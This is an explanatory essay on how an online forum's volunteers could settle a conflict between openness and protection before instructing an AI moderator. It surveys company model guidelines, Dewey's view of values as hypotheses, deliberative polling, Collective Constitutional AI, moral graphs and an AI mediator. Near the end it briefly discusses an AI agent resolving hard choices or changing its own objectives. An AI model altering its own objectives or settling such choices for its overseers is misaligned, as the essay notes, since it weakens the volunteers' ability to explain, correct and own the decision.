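The main AI companies publish guidelines on how their models should behave, and these cover some of the same decisions. OpenAI announced the current version of its guidelines, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no later revision up to 24 November. OpenAI wants its models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use judgment when instructions don't cover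 a situation.

On contested questions, the default is objectivity. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask a model to take a viewpoint, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on its guess about what they would like to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a self-described committed Democrat who asks about a US Supreme Court decision. The model should give him both sides' arguments unless he has asked for a partisan account. A model following this rule would not infer a value weight from a volunteer's choice of words. Presenting both sides can answer a question, but it doesn't tell a moderator which of three actions to take.

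The guidance on asking is more practical. An earlier version from OpenAI (2025) told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to the reasoning behind the value of information, since an answer is worth having only if it could change the action. The examples in the current version are more specific:

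- A model that is helping someone compare job offers may rely on a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it.
- If someone has asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse and then requests a chocolate cake, the model should check once and place the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask at all.
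- Before booking a business trip, the model should propose limits, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish, and then stay within them.

The job example seems the most useful for a forum because the model openly acts on a provisional weight. The trip example resembles asking the volunteers about a whole class of posts, because one approval covers many later decisions.

The new version also covers predictions of what people will decide. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage telling the model to help users reflect, for example when they might later regret an angry email. The model may raise considerations they have overlooked, but it must not treat a decision it predicts they will make as one they have already made. This rule is sensible even for a model that predicts very well, because the user still has to make the decision.

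thezvi has two criticisms that bear on undecided users. He thinks that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than the cake example allows, with at least considerable friction before they can override an earlier instruction. He also complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The cupcakes are a fair illustration. Hardly anyone would think that a ban on impulse purchases covers a children's party, whereas a forum's hard posts are hard because sensible people can't say what their own rule implies.

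Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the document sets out the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. According to thezvi, the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action. A rule about when to ask is easier for outsiders to check. A model that relies on good judgment might do better in cases that no rule anticipated, but it has to notice for itself that a user is undecided. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies to the company's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a forum that bought a purpose-built moderator couldn't assume that the moderator fit the constitution.

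Models may not always behave as either document describes. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI about its current models. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* also describes the guidelines as an evolving document, with a process for changing individual parts in response to experience and feedback.

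Infobae explains that under the Model Spec, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within both. If the volunteers set up the moderator, they would have the developer's role and could instruct it to put protection first. This ranking of authority helps a model choose between conflicting instructions, but it can't determine what the volunteers' instruction should be before they have agreed on one.

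## How a community can come to commit to a value

The volunteers could keep discussing openness and protection until they agree, and only then instruct the moderator. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) doubted that argument alone could settle such a question. He thought people learn whether a value deserves their support partly by acting on it and living with the results.

### Trying a value out

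The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates Dewey's view with a woman who loves ice cream but gets a stomach ache from it. Her love of ice cream is what Dewey called a valuing, which takes no thought. She makes a value judgment only when she asks whether to give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. If she chooses the lactose-free kind, she is predicting that she will be happy with what follows, and she can test this by eating some. Dewey concluded that people should hold value judgments provisionally, as scientists hold hypotheses, and revise them if they don't value the consequences. An argument can show that a value judgment is worth trying but can't prove it correct.

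The forum could follow his advice by adding notes to remedy posts for a month. Before starting, the volunteers would write down what they expect, such as calmer newcomers and a few annoyed authors. Afterward, they would look at everything that happened, including things they hadn't predicted, and revise the policy, their idea of what protection requires, or both.

JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015), in *Values as hypotheses*, apply Dewey's idea to design. They reject the views that values are unchangeable truths and that they merely express what a group prefers. University of Washington's *Values as Hypotheses*, a short summary of the project, argues that designers have to start from the situation and ask what action it demands, because the same value can be worth following in one situation and not in another. Designers often try instead to understand people's values first and apply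 them afterwards.

One weakness of the comparison with science is that the volunteers have to judge the trial by the values they are testing, whereas a chemist's result doesn't depend on what she hoped for. Suppose thirty authors felt patronised by the notes and four readers went back to their doctors. Someone who puts openness first may call the month a failure, while someone who puts protection first may call it a success. Dewey could reply that people often react to real consequences in ways they didn't foresee, and that these reactions are evidence. That is true, and a trial will sometimes end the argument. When it doesn't, the volunteers will have more of what Chang calls given reasons, but these may still favour neither side, and then the volunteers will have to commit themselves.

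### Procedures for larger groups

Twelve volunteers can meet and talk, but thousands of members need some organised way to work out what they value. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, is the best known. It usually runs as follows:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey its opinions.
2. They send the participants briefing material that presents competing arguments.
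3. The participants discuss the issue in small groups with a trained moderator, often over a weekend, and question panels of experts.
4. They answer the survey again in private.

The participants don't have to reach a joint decision, so someone who is still torn at the end can say so if the survey includes that option. In 2023 Meta used this method with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to ask people in four countries how AI chatbots should behave.

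Anthropic tried a quicker method the same year with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Their method builds on constitutional AI, in which a language model judges outputs against a list of principles and developers train a model on those judgments. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements, and can add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers turned the statements with broad support in both groups into principles. They then trained one model on these principles and another on Anthropic's own. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles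 showed less social bias.

Polis measures support across groups roughly like this:

$$\text{consensus} = \prod_g \frac{1 + A_g}{2 + N_g}$$

Here $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with the statement, and $N_g$ is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. Suppose the forum has two groups of 98 members. A statement that 79 people in each group support scores $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. A statement that 97 support in one group and 62 in the other has one more supporter in total but scores only $0.98 \times 0.63 \approx 0.62$. The formula therefore favours statements that neither group dislikes. It also counts a pass the same as a disagreement. If 49 people in each group agree and the other 49 pass, the statement scores 0.25, the same as if those 49 had disagreed.

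This method is good at finding values people already share but poor at settling disagreements. In Anthropic's exercise, some statements put the common good above individual liberty and others did the reverse. The researchers left out both kinds because neither had enough support in both groups. On the forum, "put openness first" and "put protection first" would probably be left out for the same reason, and the model would have to get the relative weight of openness and protection from somewhere else.

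### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that the statements people agreed on in Anthropic's exercise, such as "The AI should be fun", are a mixture of policies, goals and vague wishes. They instead collect what people attend to when making a choice that matters to them. They tested this method on 500 Americans recruited to match the country by age, sex and politics.

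1. The participant picks one of three difficult questions for a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews the participant about what a good answer should attend to. If she replies with a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan protects, or when she last made a similar choice herself.
3. The chatbot turns her replies into a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. She can edit the card until it looks right to her.
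4. She reads three generated stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and says whether that person became wiser. She can answer yes, no or not sure.
5. If a majority agrees that the person became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The result is a "moral graph".

Here, one value is "wiser" than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it makes clear what was important about the other value or balances that value against further concerns. For example, a forum member might move from "let everyone speak" to "let people tell their story without anyone taking it for medical advice". If many members thought this was progress, the forum would have found a value that covers part of what both sides wanted.

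The researchers rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages by the links leading to them. With this method, if some people judge value A wiser than value B, and others judge value D wiser than A, the support for A also counts towards D, even if nobody compared D with B. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to asking everyone to refer you to the best person they know, then following the referrals.

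The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. As more people took part, "Informed Autonomy", a value from a woman who had considered an abortion, rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers see this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. This is promising, but one value's rise doesn't show that relevant experience caused it.

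When two values conflict and the participants find no wiser third one, the researchers leave that part of the graph blank and let the model use its discretion. They did this only about 4% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how common hard choices are, because GPT-4 first grouped together values that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other, so people mostly compared values that already had something in common. A blank still accurately records that a question is unsettled, as long as the model's developer doesn't treat it as permission to supply a fixed weight.

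### An AI mediator

The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps a small group write a statement that its members can all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system applies a voting rule to these predicted rankings to select the top drafts, which the members then rank themselves. They criticise the winning draft, the system writes revised versions, and the members choose again.

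A member who is torn can say so in writing, and can object if the draft sounds too sure. But she still has to rank the drafts, and a ranking doesn't show whether she supports the statement or merely finds the wording inoffensive. On the forum, the machine might produce "We welcome personal stories and want newcomers to be safe", which everyone could sign without having decided anything about the herbal extract. The volunteers could check for this by asking each member separately what the statement implies for ten real posts. If the answers differ as much as before, the members have agreed only on the wording.

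### Working values out while using a system

People can also work out their values while they use a system. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) asked 21 people to teach an AI agent to behave respectfully in a simulated orchard, where four agents each own a quarter of the land. After each participant had judged a few episodes, a language model guessed which criteria she was using, such as whether the agent stayed on its own land. It then suggested others she might have overlooked, such as whether the agent helped to pick up rubbish, and she could revise her earlier judgments. Nine other people did a similar exercise about self-driving cars. Participants' definitions differed widely, and the system captured them better than the simpler systems the researchers tried. But if someone adds picking up rubbish to her definition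 of respect after the model suggests it, the experiment can't show whether the model reminded her of something she already valued or gave her the idea.

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) moved the work to groups. They recruited 12 researchers who used language models in their work and asked them to keep a two-week diary of replies that didn't fit the situation. In one entry, a participant had asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to protect interviewees from distress. The reply was that her research wasn't true to people's lived experience unless she involved them during a mental health crisis.

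In four workshops of about three hours, small groups then asked why such moments mattered and which values were at risk. The organisers gave them no list of values, to avoid suggesting answers. Each group chose one kind of failure, wrote a shared goal for a better system, and designed controls for it. One participant proposed sliders for trading one value against another, and another proposed a guide prompting users to consider when a language model was likely to be useful and when it wasn't.

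Some participants preferred not to use the model for certain work, and Arzberger and colleagues count this as a way of acting on one's values. Most other procedures don't give undecided people this choice. The forum could similarly keep the moderator away from remedy posts until the volunteers know what they want from it. The workshops were small, the organisers recruited through their own academic contacts, and nobody tested a working system. The workshops show that people can name values when they start from a concrete failure, but they don't show that those values last.

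In *Infrastructuring Contestability*, Mayer (2025) proposes that communities write "value profiles" that a computer can read, containing their priorities, rights and duties. Each user would choose which profiles to switch on, and could use different ones for a news feed and a family chat. A subgroup that disagreed with its community could copy the profile, change it and leave, which programmers call forking. Laws, human rights and a few other fixed rules would limit what any profile could contain. Mayer hasn't tried out the proposal.

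If readers of the forum could choose between an open profile and a protective one, the members might need to agree only on the default. That default would determine what someone sees if she received her diagnosis yesterday and hasn't chosen a profile. Profiles also need definite contents. In one of Mayer's examples, a police force's profile gives violent crime a weight of 10 and minor offences a weight of 1. Publishing such numbers lets people challenge them, but a community that hasn't decided on its weights would need a way to say so. Mayer acknowledges other risks, including communities that harden into separate camps and large groups that overpower small ones.

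### Opinions that move and opinions that settle

A procedure can change what people say without making them any surer of it. Suppose 50 of 100 members favour notes before a weekend of discussion and 70 favour them afterwards. A week later the organisers ask again, and 70 still favour notes. This looks like a settled opinion. But if every member answered at random, with a 70% chance of favouring notes, about 70 would do so each time, while the share of members who changed their answer would be

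$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$$

A group's total support for a value can stay steady while almost half its members change sides. Researchers can distinguish this from a group whose members keep their views only by asking the same people more than once.

Most of the evidence on deliberation is about how people's opinions change. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major political issues, and compared them with a control group. Their paper *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports large changes, with Democrats and Republicans moving closer together on policy and feeling less hostile towards each other. The control group makes it unlikely that news events explain this. A follow-up, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), found that participants still differed from the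 control group a year later in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement. So the weekend had lasting effects on participants, but this doesn't show that they kept the opinions they left with.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to measuring settlement in the group as a whole. It compares people's rankings of policies before and after deliberative polls. Afterwards, it was easier to line up the participants along a single dimension, which makes voting cycles less likely. The effect was stronger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement didn't generally increase. Deliberation may therefore help people see what they disagree about, which could be enough for the forum to hold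 a vote whose result doesn't depend on the order of the options.

In a study by Tessler and colleagues with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's group statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Group members also often moved towards a shared position. They may have discovered common ground, or a well-written statement may have persuaded them, and the convergence alone doesn't show which happened.

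The moral graph study relied on what people said about themselves. Participants tended to say they were clearer about what mattered to them, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if other people's values had won. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. These answers are encouraging, but the choice-blindness experiments showed that people readily endorse a position presented as their own, and each participant had just approved a card written for them by a fluent chatbot.

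A better test would ask each participant the hard questions twice before the procedure and twice some weeks after it, in varied wording. A control group would answer equally often, because practice alone may make answers more stable. The organisers should also let people say they can't decide. Some participants who began with a quick, confident answer may end up less sure because they have understood the other side, which can be a good result even though their answers become less stable.

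### Room for dissent

Procedures like these tend to end when the organisers have a result. Dobbe and colleagues argue that people need ways to object before, during and after a commitment to a value, and they assign these ways of objecting to different stages of building a system. In their example, Amazon and the ACLU disagreed about what protection meant in the case of Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition tool.

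| Stage | What people could dispute about Rekognition | What the developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Whether to build in limits on its use, or let it use whatever signals make it more accurate | Check the design with those it will affect, rule out some features and uses in advance, and stay willing not to build it |
| Training | Whether testing should concentrate on the needs of paying customers or on hidden bias and misuse | Agree as a team on how to divide the effort, and plan further checks for after release |
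| Deployment | Whether the people it affects are consumers with a contract or citizens with rights | Let people leave ("exit") and let them raise concerns that get a response ("voice") |

The design stage matters most for a group that hasn't made up its mind, because objections are easiest to act on before the system is built. Dobbe and colleagues mention Phoenix residents who complained about Waymo's self-driving cars: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". Waymo regularly publishes safety reports, but these can't resolve a complaint about not being asked. The forum's members could likewise object to having an AI moderator judge remedies at all, and a survey about notes and removals wouldn't reveal that objection.

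At the training stage, Amazon gave customers of its facial recognition tool a slider for setting how confident the tool had to be before it reported a match, with advice on settings for different uses. The slider lets a police force express its priorities but does nothing for people the tool wrongly matches, and Dobbe and colleagues doubt that such a slider shows agreement among everyone concerned. For this stage, they propose consensus within the engineering team, which has the same limitation unless the team brings in outsiders.

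Exit and voice are hard to provide for people who aren't users. Someone filmed by a street camera, for example, can't opt out as easily as a user can close an account. Dobbe and colleagues suggest a channel through which vulnerable groups could opt out of public uses, or an agreement that private customers would have to pass on to anyone whose data they use. On the forum, authors could appeal against a note, but readers who never saw a removed post don't know they have something to object to. A public list of removals, without the advice itself, would give them some chance to object. The scheme sets no threshold for how much dissent should stop a project, so a developer could listen to every objection and carry on regardless. A rule, fixed in advance, about which objections require a new decision would make the scheme stronger.

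### When the commitment is the community's own

If protection and openness are on a par, as Chang thinks options in hard choices are, two groups of members can go through one of these procedures carefully and commit to different values without either having gone wrong. A natural way to check whether the first group's commitment is really its own is to repeat the procedure with other members and another facilitator, but a different result would not prove that the first was an accident or that anybody was manipulated.

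A pattern in the differences would be more revealing. Suppose two facilitators each lead ten groups, with members assigned at random. If five of one facilitator's groups and six of the other's choose protection, the groups are probably deciding for themselves. If the figures are nine and two, the facilitators are probably determining the choice. The same check works for software, briefing material and the order of the questions.

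The moral graph particularly needs such a check because its stories favour one direction. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom, because they wanted people to judge wisdom in their specific sense and not simply pick a favourite. They acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. As a check, they could show half the participants a story that runs in the opposite direction. The arrow reflects good storytelling if most people say that the character became wiser both in moving from openness to protection and in moving from protection to openness.

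Members can also test their own commitment. The organisers could tell them how the procedure might have steered them, wait a few weeks, and ask whether they still stand by the result. They could also look at what members do when keeping the commitment means losing something, for instance when a popular author threatens to leave over a note. A value that people have merely got used to might pass these tests too. But if members abandon a commitment once they learn how they arrived at it, it was probably never theirs.

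If seven of the twelve volunteers vote for protection, the forum has a policy, but the other five don't acquire the value. Under Gilbert's account of joint commitment, they are bound only if they agreed to accept the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* notes that for Dewey, what matters about majority rule is how the majority is formed. The volunteers can ask whether the minority had the same information and time to speak as the majority, and whether its arguments changed the proposal. If so, they can fairly say "the forum has decided, and some of us disagree," but "the forum believes in protection" would claim more than the vote established.

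### Whether the system may decide

Wang argues that an AI agent would lack the autonomy to resolve a hard choice even if it could recognise one, and calls this limitation the resolution problem. The problem matters if discussion drags on and the volunteers are tempted to let the moderator settle the matter. Resolving a hard choice here means forming a preference through deliberation after having none. Tossing a coin or applying a fixed formula produces an action but leaves the choice as hard as before. Sartre's student would have made himself into a somewhat different person if he had decided to join the Free French by thinking it through, but not if he had tossed a coin.

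An AI agent that recognised a hard choice could hand it to a human, pick at random or, if it ever gained that autonomy, resolve the choice itself. Chang favours keeping a human involved. Wang points out that this isn't always practical, because a self-driving car might face many such choices on one trip and can't consult its passenger about each. Picking at random is quick, takes few resources and is perhaps fair. But it also breaks the link between the agent's reasons and its action, so if anyone ever wants to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, agents that can really resolve them would have an advantage. Wang admits that this is a big "if", since most philosophers doubt that such systems can be accountable at all.

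The reasons against letting an agent change its own objectives are stronger. The agent might change them for the worse, and its decisions would become harder to explain. Perhaps humans should also make some choices between values themselves, even if a machine could make them well. Wang leaves the question open and recommends weighing the gains and risks as the technology develops.

The forum's case is easier to answer than Wang's general question. Remedy posts don't require split-second decisions, and people are available to deliberate. More importantly, a moderator that made the choice itself would settle only its own priorities. The volunteers could agree to abide by its choice, as people sometimes agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling, but that would commit them only to a procedure. Even if the moderator chose protection, none of the volunteers would have come to stand by that value,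 and the first upsetting case would probably restart the argument.

The moderator can help in more modest ways. It could collect past posts on which volunteers disagreed, describe what would have happened to them under each policy, or draft a compromise for the volunteers to criticise. It could also apply a temporary rule while they deliberate. Such help can also influence the outcome, so the volunteers should sometimes hold a discussion without it and compare the results.

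### Recording a provisional commitment

If the volunteers do commit, the moderator needs to know how far the commitment extends and how firm it is. A bare instruction such as "put protection first" contains neither. A more useful record might look like this:

| Entry | What the forum records |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Readers deserve a warning, so the moderator adds a note. Authors deserve a hearing, so it doesn't remove the post. |
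| Scope | Posts that recommend unproven remedies. The moderator still removes any post that tells readers to stop prescribed treatment. |
| How it was made | Twelve volunteers voted after a month's trial and two meetings. They did not consult readers. |
| Dissent | Nine in favour. Two want removal, because they think frightened readers skip the notes. One is undecided. |
| What reopens it | A reader reports stopping medication after seeing a post with a note, five of the first 20 authors leave within a month, or three volunteers ask for a review. |
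| Expiry | Six months, unless the volunteers renew it. |

The scope keeps the moderator from applying a decision about herbal extracts to, say, posts that criticise hospitals, which the volunteers never discussed. The dissent has to include reasons as well as numbers. Next year's volunteers can learn very little from "two against", but they can investigate the claim that frightened readers skip notes. The undecided volunteer needs a separate entry, because counting her with either side would record a judgment she hasn't made.

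Conditions for reopening the question work best if the volunteers set them in advance. Otherwise those who like the policy will explain away each bad result, and those who dislike it will demand a review after every complaint. The volunteers can also calculate how often a condition is likely to trigger a review. Suppose 10% of authors normally leave within a month of posting, and the volunteers agree to review the policy if five or more of the first 20 leave. If notes make no difference, the chance of a needless review is about 4%. If notes raise the rate to 30%, the chance of a review is about 76%. Reviewing the policy after four departures would catch the problem 89% of the time, but would raise the chance of a needless review to 13%. The lower threshold suits volunteers who worry more about driving authors away than about needless reviews.

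A commitment with an expiry date can still be a real one, because the volunteers can stand firmly by a value within its scope without promising to do so for ever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey thought even the best-confirmed value judgments hold only provisionally. A fixed review date may make the volunteers steadier in the meantime, because they don't have to argue the whole matter again each time a difficult post comes in. A volunteer who joins in the fourth month hasn't made this commitment, so the others should show her the record, including the dissent, and ask whether she is willing to stand by the policy until the review.
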